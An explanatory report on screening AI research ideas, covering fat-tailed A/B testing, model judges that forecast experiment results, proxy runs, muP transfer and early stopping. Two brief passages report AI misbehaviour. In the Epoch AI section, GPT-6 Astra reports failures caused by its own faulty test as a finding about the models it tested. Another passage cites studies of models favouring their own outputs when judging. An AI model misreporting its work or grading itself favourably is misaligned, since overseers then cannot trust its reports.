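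Companies face a closely related problem when they test product changes on their websites. They have a limited number of users and must decide whether to test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show that the better choice depends on the tail of the distribution of gains. A few large tests are best if the tail is thin enough, but if it is very heavy, the company should test more ideas, even with fewer users for each.

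*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018 draft) sets out the model. Each idea has an unknown true gain, and a test on n users measures it with a standard error of σ/√n. The company adopts every idea whose expected gain is positive given the test result. Ideas and users are scarce, but running a test costs nothing in itself, and the gains from different ideas add up.

The dividing line is an exponent of 3, and a rough argument explains why. Suppose the company adopts only ideas whose measured gain is at least five standard errors above zero. It will then almost certainly catch any idea whose true gain is at least seven standard errors. With a Pareto tail, the average value of those ideas per test is

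∫ from 7σ/√n to ∞ of x · x^(−α−1) dx, which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

When α is below 3, the exponent on n is less than one, so each additional user adds less value than the one before, and it is better to spread users over more ideas. When α is above 3, a small test rarely changes anyone's mind about an idea that is probably bad, so each additional user adds more value than the one before until the test is large enough to change minds.

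With a tail exponent of 1.2, the value of a test grows only as n^0.1, where n is the number of users in the test. Testing ten times as many ideas, each with a tenth of the users, would raise the total value about eightfold. With an exponent of 5, the same change would cut the total value by 90%. This approximation applies only to small tests, because adding users eventually brings diminishing returns whatever the exponent.

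Azevedo and colleagues estimated the exponent from 1,466 Bing experiments, which averaged about 20 million users each. For the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, the exponent was about 1.15. They calculated that a test with one million users would give 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by 18%, if the extra ideas were as good as the rest.

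*The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the study, in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains. Other researchers have reported heavy tails at Facebook and eBay, according to *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019).

According to that overview, when tails are heavy, a small gain measured in a small test is probably luck and should be discounted heavily, but a very large one is probably real and needs hardly any discount. In the overview's example, a company that can adopt ideas at no cost should accept a gain of only 0.47 standard errors. If adopting an idea has a modest cost, the threshold rises to 2.39, and if the cost is five times higher, it rises only to 3.61. A laboratory could use low-compute runs to find outliers, then repeat only those.

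In one area of Bing, about 20% of the changes engineers developed failed preliminary tests and never reached users. An initial analysis suggested that these tests predicted real results poorly, so the rejected changes may have been as good as the rest. Azevedo and colleagues therefore recommend much less screening where tails are heavy. Their argument would be weaker if the screening predicted results well.

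They also warn against applying the Bing estimates elsewhere. Even at Bing, the exponents for two measures of long-term use were about 4, which would favor large tests. Machine learning poses a further difficulty because a small training run can give the wrong answer however often it is repeated, whereas a small A/B test is a noisy version of a large one. For example, a small run would have revealed the Transformer's advantage but not that of Chinchilla scaling.

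### Keeping some runs for rejected ideas

If small trials are reliable enough to reveal very large gains, a laboratory should run some of them on ideas that its judge rejects. Of 1,000 ideas, the screen described above approves about 350, which hold 66% of the value. The 650 rejected ideas hold the other 34%, but a full-scale run on one of them yields, on average, less than a third as much value as a run on an approved idea.

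Suppose a trial that uses a tenth of the compute of a full run can detect only the top 1% of good ideas. Trying all 650 rejected ideas this way would use as much compute as 65 full runs, or about 16% of the total, and recover 23% of the value. Per unit of compute, the trials would yield nearly twice as much value as the approved ideas. With an exponent of 3, they would yield only about a sixth as much, so the laboratory should skip most of them.

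A laboratory that can't try every rejected idea should pick some at random, because choosing the ones the judge scored highest would repeat the judge's mistakes. A random sample also shows how often the judge is wrong, though mostly about ordinary ideas. In this example, 65 randomly chosen rejects would contain about two good ideas, but only a 5% chance of one from the top 1%. A laboratory could therefore use its judge for years without learning that the judge rejects the most valuable ideas.

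Safdar and Saadeldin suggest a more targeted rule that requires the agent to try a mechanism it has not used before every few experiments, whatever the estimated chance of success. This directs runs to the ideas an overcautious judge is most likely to get wrong. They haven't tested the rule, and a laboratory that adopts it can expect long stretches without a success, as in Prime Intellect's experiment with new ideas.

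## Predicting whether an idea will work before running it

How useful a judge is for screening ideas depends on how accurately it forecasts their results, which several groups have measured since 2025. The earliest studies took outcomes from published papers, which supply thousands of examples but may include unfair comparisons. In other studies, researchers ran the ideas themselves on much smaller problems.

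Most of these tests ask a model to choose the better of two ideas. To relate such a score to a correlation, suppose again that predictions and true gains are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The difference between two predictions then has the same correlation with the difference between the two gains, and the judge picks the better idea with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A judge that is right 60% of the time has a correlation of about 0.31, and one that is right 75% of the time has a correlation of about 0.71. By the square-root rule, a laboratory that runs the judge's favorite idea gets about 31% of the best idea's advantage with the first judge and about 71% with the second.

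### Choosing between published ideas

Wen and colleagues (not the group that re-tested optimizers) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of past ideas to predict which idea in each pair worked better, then tested it on 1,585 newer pairs from AI conference papers. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, and the winner was the one that did better on most of that paper's benchmarks. The idea descriptions left out the results. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, so the model could not have remembered the outcome.

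The trained model chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 51% without the extra training. Other leading models of that period, such as o3, did little better than that 51%, even with a tool for finding related papers. The same training raised GPT-3.5, an older model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. This suggests that the data contain no simple pattern that any model could learn, and that knowledge of recent research helps.

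The scores may understate the untrained models' skill. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted conflicting answers as wrong. Under this rule, tossing a coin each time would score 25%, while picking one idea at random and keeping that choice in both orders would score 50%. A model that gave conflicting answers on 30% of pairs and was right about 73% of the rest would also score 51%. Such a model would have some skill, partly hidden by a tendency to pick whichever idea came first.

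The comparison with people was much smaller. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics, and showed them 45 pairs in total. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the model's lead could be luck. The model faced a stricter test, though, because the researchers saw each pair in only one order.

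They also tested the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline, so always picking the new idea could also have scored well if most of the ideas had succeeded, as could always picking the baseline if most had failed.

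Mule and colleagues got similar accuracy from a much smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on benchmarks, and asked models which idea in each pair had scored higher on a particular benchmark. The rule about swapped order applied here too. A version of Qwen3 with eight billion parameters scored 20% to 25% before training and 77.1% after it, on 869 test pairs. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

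The small model's lead disappeared outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The change of field may not explain the whole drop, because these pairs also came from newer papers and included some with closer results.

The model learned something more general than which kinds of method were winning on the training leaderboards at the time. It scored 63.4% on the test set from Wen and colleagues, and a version trained to reason before answering reached 67.5%. The main test could not show this, because its ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training examples. A model that had learned only what was winning then could have done well on that test, but it would be less useful for judging next year's ideas.

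### What a model learns from unfair comparisons

The main objection to both studies is that their labels come from papers, where which idea wins often depends on unequal tuning. A model trained on these labels may learn to predict what papers report, which is of little use to a laboratory deciding what to run.

Checking the data by hand doesn't remove this problem. Wen and colleagues paid students to compare the test pairs with the original papers, and the rate of errors found fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checks to 2.5% in the fourth. The students corrected misread tables and removed some plainly unfair comparisons, but a results table doesn't show whether a baseline's learning rate was badly chosen.

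Most of the evidence suggests that the model isn't just guessing which idea is the authors' own. Accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea's description made little difference. Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as favoring more specialized ideas. Across 289 of these, accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut favored the right answer and 68.5% when it favored the wrong one. The model seems to use such features somewhat, but it doesn't depend on them.

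A model could pass all these checks for superficial shortcuts and still be wrong about which ideas work. Some kinds of method may regularly get inflated results, for example because they have more settings to tune, and the model could learn to predict those inflated results from the content of the ideas.

Suppose fair re-tests would reverse a fifth of the labels. A model that agrees with the papers 77% of the time could then be right on 95% of fair comparisons, if its mistakes were unrelated to the papers' mistakes. It would be right on 66% if it agreed with wrong labels as often as with right ones, and on only 57% if it had learned the bias so well that it agreed with every wrong label. Re-running a random sample of the pairs with equal tuning would narrow this range, but nobody seems to have done so.

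The two datasets probably have different biases. Wen and colleagues used only pairs from within one paper because results from different papers may rest on different settings or data. But this often means comparing a method its inventors cared about with a baseline they had less reason to tune. On a leaderboard, most results come from a method's own inventors, though one method may use a far larger model than another. A model that had learned only the quirks of leaderboards should have failed on pairs from within papers. Mule and colleagues' model scored 67.5% on those pairs, which is therefore some evidence of real skill, although both datasets could share other biases, such as one toward fashionable ideas.

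### Forecasts checked by running the ideas

The objection doesn't apply to studies that produce their own outcomes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 past machine learning contests. They paired programs written for the same contest and asked language models which program in each pair had scored higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

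The models' predictions were 56.7% accurate when they were given only the task and the two programs, and 61.3% accurate when they were also given a written report on the dataset. A report on a different dataset gave 56.8%, so the gain came from the report's content rather than its length. Accuracy was also higher for more confident predictions, so a laboratory could act on those and run the programs for the rest.

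The 18,438 pairs are weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs would be, because each program appears in about 41 of them. Still, the model's 61.5% is well below the trained models' 77% and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. When the model ranked a whole list of programs, its ranking had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the true order, and its first choice was the best program 31% of the time. This is a problem for screening, where the judge must find the best few of many candidates.

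Bansal and colleagues tested much newer models and asked them to predict how much each change would raise or lower the score. They started with working programs for eight small contest tasks, such as detecting abusive comments and identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 then proposed and implemented 288 changes to these programs. To get a mix of outcomes, the researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and the other half to seem plausible but make it worse.

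Five models then predicted the new score from the existing program, the idea and the edited code, without knowing which kind of idea it was. These are the results for the 269 ideas with usable data:

| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
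| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

An R² of 0.49 corresponds to picking the better of two ideas about 75% of the time. Opus 5.5, with no special training, therefore predicted real outcomes about as well as the trained models had predicted published ones. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the newest models are clearly useful for telling better ideas from worse ones.

Some of this success may come from the deliberately bad ideas. In a research loop, every proposal is meant to help, so the judge has to separate good attempts from bad ones, which is probably harder than spotting an idea designed to fail. Someone who knew only which ideas were meant to help, and predicted accordingly, would have been right about the direction roughly 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 scored eight points higher without this information.

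The slope is the average increase in the predicted change when the actual change is one unit larger. All five slopes are well below 1, so the models underestimated large changes. An uncertain forecaster should do this, although Bansal and colleagues treat it as a flaw. If a forecaster can explain only half of the variation, its best guesses have to be less extreme than the outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope equal to its R².

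A laboratory sees the forecast before the result, so it needs to know how much actual change to expect per unit of predicted change. On average, this is R² divided by the slope, which is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and about 0.62 for Kimi K3. Every slope in the table is higher than the R² beside it, so the ratio is always below 1 and the predictions were too extreme by this standard. Making the forecasts larger would therefore make them less accurate. But a laboratory should also expect some of its best results to come from ideas with modest forecasts.

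### Where the forecasts succeed and fail

The forecasts were much better on some tasks than on others. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on abusive comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds. For GPT-6 Astra, it ranged from 0.81 on a tabular-data task to 0.02 on classifying leaves. With only about 34 ideas per task, one or two extreme results could produce much of this variation. Even so, the two image tasks were the hardest for the best model. A laboratory couldn't assume a judge that works on one problem will work on the next.

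Some results can be predicted by reading the idea's description carefully. In one task, the program had to predict whether a request for free pizza on an internet forum would succeed. One idea was to add an input showing whether the name of the person who gave the pizza was known on the forum, which almost reveals the answer. It improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss.

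Opus 5.5 was wrong about an idea for identifying dog breeds, which was to make the penalty on large parameters in the initial classifier ten times stronger. The proposer expected this to hurt, and Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. Whether such a penalty is too weak or too strong depends on the data, the model and the other settings, so general reasoning doesn't give the answer. If this case is typical, a judge should be better at catching conceptual mistakes than at predicting the effects of settings.

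More reasoning helped the three strongest models. For Opus 5.5, R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning level to 0.49 at the highest. These three models also did worse when they saw only the description of an idea and not the code. The best results therefore apply to predictions made after an agent has written the program, so screening this way saves running the program but not writing it.

For most ideas, though, the choice of model to write the code made little difference. Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The other eight were mostly ideas that were vague or had a failed run. This is encouraging for judges that work from descriptions, at least if the descriptions are precise.

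Each idea ran only once, so some of the variation in results is chance and no judge could have reached an R² of 1. If a fifth of the variation was noise, the best possible R² would be 0.8, and 0.49 would be a better result than it seems. But the contests are old and public, so the models' training data probably included discussion of them, which may have raised the score. No run lasted more than 15 minutes and none trained a language model, so the study can't show how well these models would judge ideas for the expensive runs where a good forecast would save the most.

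### Ideas that sound good

A judge can also go wrong by rewarding ideas that sound promising. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured the difference with human reviewers. They began with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from researchers and some from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already rated the ideas on paper. Forty-three researchers then each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average, and new reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average ratings out of ten:

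| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas were rated clearly higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but lost that advantage afterwards. They then scored lower than the human ideas, though with 43 projects that difference could be chance. The researchers had to replace some impractical parts of the AI's plans, such as hiring native speakers to rate the results, but the pattern was the same without the six projects where this happened.

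Si and colleagues found that reviewers often assumed that an untested method would work. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict", and then judged the idea as if the experiments would succeed. When reviewers could see results, they paid far more attention to baselines, experimental design and the size of the gains.

More important for screening, the early ratings barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between expected and final effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For excitement about the AI's ideas, it was −0.32. The samples are small enough that a true correlation of 0.4 could have gone unnoticed, and the later ratings were still opinions. But a judge trained to imitate reviewers would learn little from ratings like these, and it might be especially easy to fool with ideas from another language model.

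Popularity is also hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally poorly at ranking 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations, based on summaries of the methods without results. Given the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, Gemini produced a ranking that had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true one. Citations also depend on fame and timing, so a model that fails this test may still be able to predict which methods work.

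### Judgment in longer research tasks

Besides predicting a score, research judgment includes choosing the question, designing a test that can answer it and noticing when a result is an error. The research organization Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, including planning research projects and running pilot experiments, and grades them by the standards it applies to its employees.

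In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the best models met about 65% of these standards. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

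An agent that makes this mistake in a research loop could reject a good idea because of its own faulty test. The forecasting studies mostly don't measure this kind of error, because researchers designed the tests and the models only had to predict the scores.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that six newer models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, also fell short of the standard for employees.

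A model that judges research may also favor its own work. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models rated their own outputs higher, although part of this effect disappeared once researchers accounted for the quality of the answers and of the judge. They found no similar bias in forecasts, where the models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of others. Asking for a specific number may leave less room for favoritism than asking which piece of work is better. If so, a laboratory should have its judge predict a measurable result rather than say whether an idea is good.

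### How well people predict

These studies contain surprisingly little evidence that people can predict results. On the 45 pairs from Wen and colleagues, the majority vote of five experts did no better than chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority on their topic 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five guessed at random. The chance rate is above 50% because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. The experts therefore shared few opinions about which ideas would win.

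Wen and colleagues also calculated a "ceiling" for human performance by keeping only the most accurate expert on each topic, which gave 60.0%. But they chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each judged nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best would get about 69% right on average, so 60% is not evidence of skill.

Researchers may still have some skill at predicting whether an idea will work. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and judged other people's ideas from written summaries, whereas a researcher who has worked on one system for a year knows which changes have failed before and how much the results usually vary. Both ideas in each pair had also made it into a published paper, so the test left out nearly all the ideas that a researcher would have rejected at once. People may be good at rejecting those and still be unable to choose between two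 reasonable methods.

The same limitation affects models trained on published pairs, since their training data includes few ideas too weak to publish. Bansal and colleagues studied decisions closer to those a laboratory faces, but they did not ask any people to make the same predictions, so it is unknown whether Opus 5.5 judges those 269 ideas better or worse than an experienced engineer would.

None of these studies has measured how much better the best researchers are than average ones at predicting results. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a large gap in their forecast, based on a survey of eight people, and the experts in these tests each judged too few pairs to reveal such a gap. A laboratory could measure it by having its researchers write down a prediction before every run, which would take a few minutes each time. It could also use those predictions to check whether a model does better.

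## Small-scale trials and early stopping as a filter

A laboratory can screen ideas by running a small or short version of each, called a proxy experiment, and continuing only with the best. This works if small runs rank ideas in roughly the same order as large ones.

### Successive halving

The standard procedure is successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied to the search for good hyperparameters. It gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worst half, gives the survivors more, and repeats until one is left. In an example from Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, each round keeps the best third:

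| Round | Ideas | Compute for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 unit | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 units | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 units | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 units | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 units | 81 |

The five rounds use 405 units, while running all 81 ideas in full would use 6,561, about 16 times as much. Resuming each survivor where it stopped, instead of restarting it, would cut the total to 297. But then every comparison would be between unfinished runs, whose ranking can change as the learning rate falls.

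The procedure finds the best of the 81 ideas, which may still be worse than the existing method. To find out, a laboratory also has to run the existing method at full size.

The best idea has to survive four cuts. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it survives all four only 66% of the time. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that successive halving needs a high correlation between rankings at different budgets. If scores after one unit of compute and final scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the best of 81 ideas survives the first cut about 99% of the time. This falls to about 81% with a correlation of 0.5 and about 62% with a correlation of 0.3.

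Li and colleagues show that if every run's current loss is within a distance d of its final loss, an early comparison of two runs is certain to rank them correctly only if their final losses differ by more than 2d. Randomly chosen settings often lead to very different final losses, so the bad ones are easy to spot early. Hyperband, which repeats successive halving with several starting budgets, found good settings for image networks over 20 times faster than random search. Plausible improvements to a strong baseline have much closer final losses, so they probably need longer trials.

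Even among random settings, dropping candidates as early as possible isn't always best. On one small image network, the schedule in the table did worse than one that started with 27 candidates at three units each.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A model's best settings change with its size, so a small trial can mislead even if it has no noise. The maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules meant to keep the best settings the same as the model's size changes. Yang, Hu and colleagues worked out the rules for Adam and tested them on language models in *Tensor Programs V* (2022).

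The width of a network is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate η at each step, and many of these changes push the sum in the same direction. One step therefore changes the unit's output by roughly

n · η · (typical size of an input).

A network twice as wide reacts about twice as strongly to the same learning rate. If the learning rate for these weights is divided by the width, n cancels out. With Adam, muP scales the parts of a network as follows:

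| Part of the network | Learning rate | Variance of starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Same at every width | Same at every width |
| Hidden weights | Proportional to 1/width | Proportional to 1/width |
| Output weights | Proportional to 1/width | Proportional to 1/width² |

In a Transformer, muP also divides attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors, instead of by its square root. Each step then has about the same effect on a given layer at any width, so the same value of η stays close to the best. Lowering a single learning rate for all layers in wider models would not achieve this, because the effect of a step on the input layer doesn't grow with width, so that layer would hardly learn.

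In a simple image network with ordinary scaling, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, but it stayed nearly constant under muP. Yang and colleagues also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model beat the published model of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. Some of that gain may have come from the new model's higher numerical precision and different way of encoding word positions.

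A translation experiment shows why muP makes small-scale comparisons fairer. For the compute of five tuning trials on the full model, Yang and colleagues could run 64 trials on a model a quarter as wide. With muP, the settings they found on the small model gave the full model a median translation score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for the five direct trials. When they copied settings from the small model without muP, training broke down.

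A laboratory can therefore run a thorough search for both the baseline and the new method, and is less likely to reject a good idea at a larger size because the copied settings no longer suit it. Each optimizer needs its own scaling rules, though, as Qiu and colleagues found with Muon.

### Where the transfer of settings fails

Yang and colleagues did not expect the best dropout or weight decay settings to carry over from a small model to a larger one, because these depend on both model size and the amount of data. They also found that the small model has to be big enough and trained for long enough, for example with a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps.

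Depth is a further problem because the original muP theory covers only width. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings from a 12-layer image network worked on networks of similar depth, but a much deeper network learned poorly with them. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes work extending muP to depth and to other optimizers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tests rules for models that grow up to eightfold in both width and depth, including with a version of the Muon optimizer.

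*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings also change with the number of training tokens, although the original experiments suggested that settings carry over to longer runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research indicating that muP helps mainly early in training unless weight decay is adjusted too.

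*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) explains why. AdamW normally multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, so when muP lowers η in a wide model, it also weakens the shrinkage. Multiplying by 1 − λ instead keeps the shrinkage the same at every width, and this did more than muP to make models of different widths learn alike for most of training. Qiu and colleagues got good results with shrinkage that falls with width, so the best rule is unsettled.

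### How well small runs rank large ones

The most direct evidence comes from choosing training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 language models on 25 text collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It then checked whether the better of two collections for small models was also better for the largest ones, judged by average accuracy on ten question-answering benchmarks.

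Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly, and each run took only about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run. If the scores are jointly normal, 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, which is high enough to make the first cut in successive halving fairly safe. The 80% is also better than the 75% implied by the best forecasts Bansal and colleagues obtained without running anything, though the two tests involved very different choices.

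The accuracy of predictions from small runs depended heavily on the benchmark. Small runs predicted results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the target run's compute. Predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly useful until the runs were nearly as large as the target.

Prediction accuracy also depended on how the small models were scored. Small models almost never solve programming problems, so the share they solve is of little use for prediction. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, prediction accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

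Ranking methods at one small model size can't show whether one will overtake another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, but none led to better decisions than ranking at one size with the same compute. Part of the remaining error was noise, since even billion-parameter models trained on the same data could differ by about two points between random seeds.

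Every collection in that study used the same training settings at a given model size, although different data may need different settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a well-known text collection with a version with more duplicates removed. The original looked better at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the ranking. A large training run would normally use settings tuned to the chosen data, so a ranking at one shared setting may not predict which collection would work best.

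Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. To see why this helps, let g be the gradient on the training data, h the gradient on the validation data, and H the curvature of the validation loss. After one step of gradient descent,

change in validation loss ≈ −η · (h · g) + (η²/2) · (gᵀHg).

With a tiny learning rate η, the second term is almost zero, and the ranking depends mainly on whether the training data move the model in a direction that also helps on the validation data. Across 23 data collections, using a tiny learning rate raised the rank correlation between 125-million-parameter models and individually tuned billion-parameter models above 0.95, which means roughly 90% of pairs were in the right order. The method probably won't help with ideas about optimizers or learning-rate schedules, because a tiny learning rate would hardly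 test them.

Small trials that predict well for one kind of idea may not do so for another. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which small runs accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model that used 1,000 times as much compute. But other studies found that such predictions failed when the mix of training data or other settings changed. König and colleagues argue that small runs alone can never establish that their results carry over, so someone has to check with a larger run. An ability that appears only above a certain size can't be studied below it.

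### Testing an automated researcher's method on a production model

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine AI agents the task of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The experiments used small models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters.

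The researchers first tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, retuning only the settings. The best method worked on both mathematics and programming, and the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how often the weak model's labels are wrong and corrects them. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

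One attempt with one method can't show that the agents' ideas generally fail at scale. The method relies on the strong model's preferences between answers, and the researchers got only a weak signal of these from Sonnet 4. They suspect that a better way of eliciting the preferences would have helped. Still, a high score on small models did not predict a useful gain in production, even for a method that had beaten every human baseline.

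### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

A laboratory can also start each run at full size and stop the unpromising ones early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help decide which runs to stop. They collected 682 real training runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that individuals and small groups had shared online. They gave each forecaster the first 20% of a run's curve, and also gave the language models the run's settings, description and parts of its code.

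The study measures skill by comparing a forecaster's error with the error from assuming that the latest value will never change. Skill is 0 if the errors are equal and 1 for a perfect forecast.

| Runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning losses | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Shared online | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

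On smooth loss curves, the language models were barely better than a statistical method that was given no information about the experiment. They were clearly better on noisy rewards, but their forecasts there were much less accurate than on loss curves. The runs shared online were hard for every method to forecast, mainly because their logs contained few measurements. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar past runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%, so a laboratory with good records could expect better forecasts.

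No forecaster gave reliable warning of failing runs. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that later failed, for example because the reward collapsed, with 200 healthy ones. Shortly before a failure, the two language models rated the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time. In a more realistic test, which allowed each forecaster false alarms on about one healthy run in five, the language models caught 22% to 36% of the failures. The best forecaster, a simple statistical model, caught 41%, excluding one rule that used the same measurement the researchers had used to label many of the failures.

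Forecasts of ordinary runs were more useful when the forecasting models knew what would change later in training. The researchers trained 72 small language models, half of them with code that stopped updating the word embeddings 30% of the way through training. The forecasters saw only the part of each training curve before this change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed only in this way. Choosing the run that was ahead at the end of the visible part of the curve was right 46% of the time.

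A second set of runs included 18 pairs in which the run that was behind at the 20% mark finished ahead. Both models chose the wrong run in every pair when they had only the curves, but the right one every time when they had the descriptions. The changes had large effects, so this doesn't show that the models could recognize a small improvement.

### How much early stopping saved

Zhao and colleagues then replayed ten groups of completed pretraining runs. If a laboratory trains n runs for 20% of their length and finishes m of them, it uses this share of the full budget:

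0.2 + 0.8 · m/n.

The goal was to finish at least one run whose final loss was close to the lowest in its group, with a gap of no more than about 1% of the group's range of final losses. With GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, only one run per group had to be finished. Keeping the current leaders instead meant finishing a quarter of the runs in the six groups from the Marin project and half in the four groups from DCLM. Compared with keeping the leaders, the forecasts therefore saved 33.5% of the training budget on the Marin runs and 42.6% on the DCLM runs.

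These savings depend heavily on the 1% target. On the Marin runs, finishing only the current leader missed the best result by an average of 4.4% of the range, so with a 5% target the forecasts would have saved nothing there. The forecasts gave no advantage on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Across 33 groups of all kinds, when both methods finished a quarter of the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as keeping the leaders in 30 groups, better in one, and worse in two.

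A more accurate forecaster doesn't necessarily pick better runs. Claude Opus 5 had higher skill than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Marin runs, but its single picks fell short of the best result by an average of 19% of the range. An error that affects every run in a group equally lowers skill without changing the ranking, while a small error about the two best runs can lead the forecaster to pick the wrong one.

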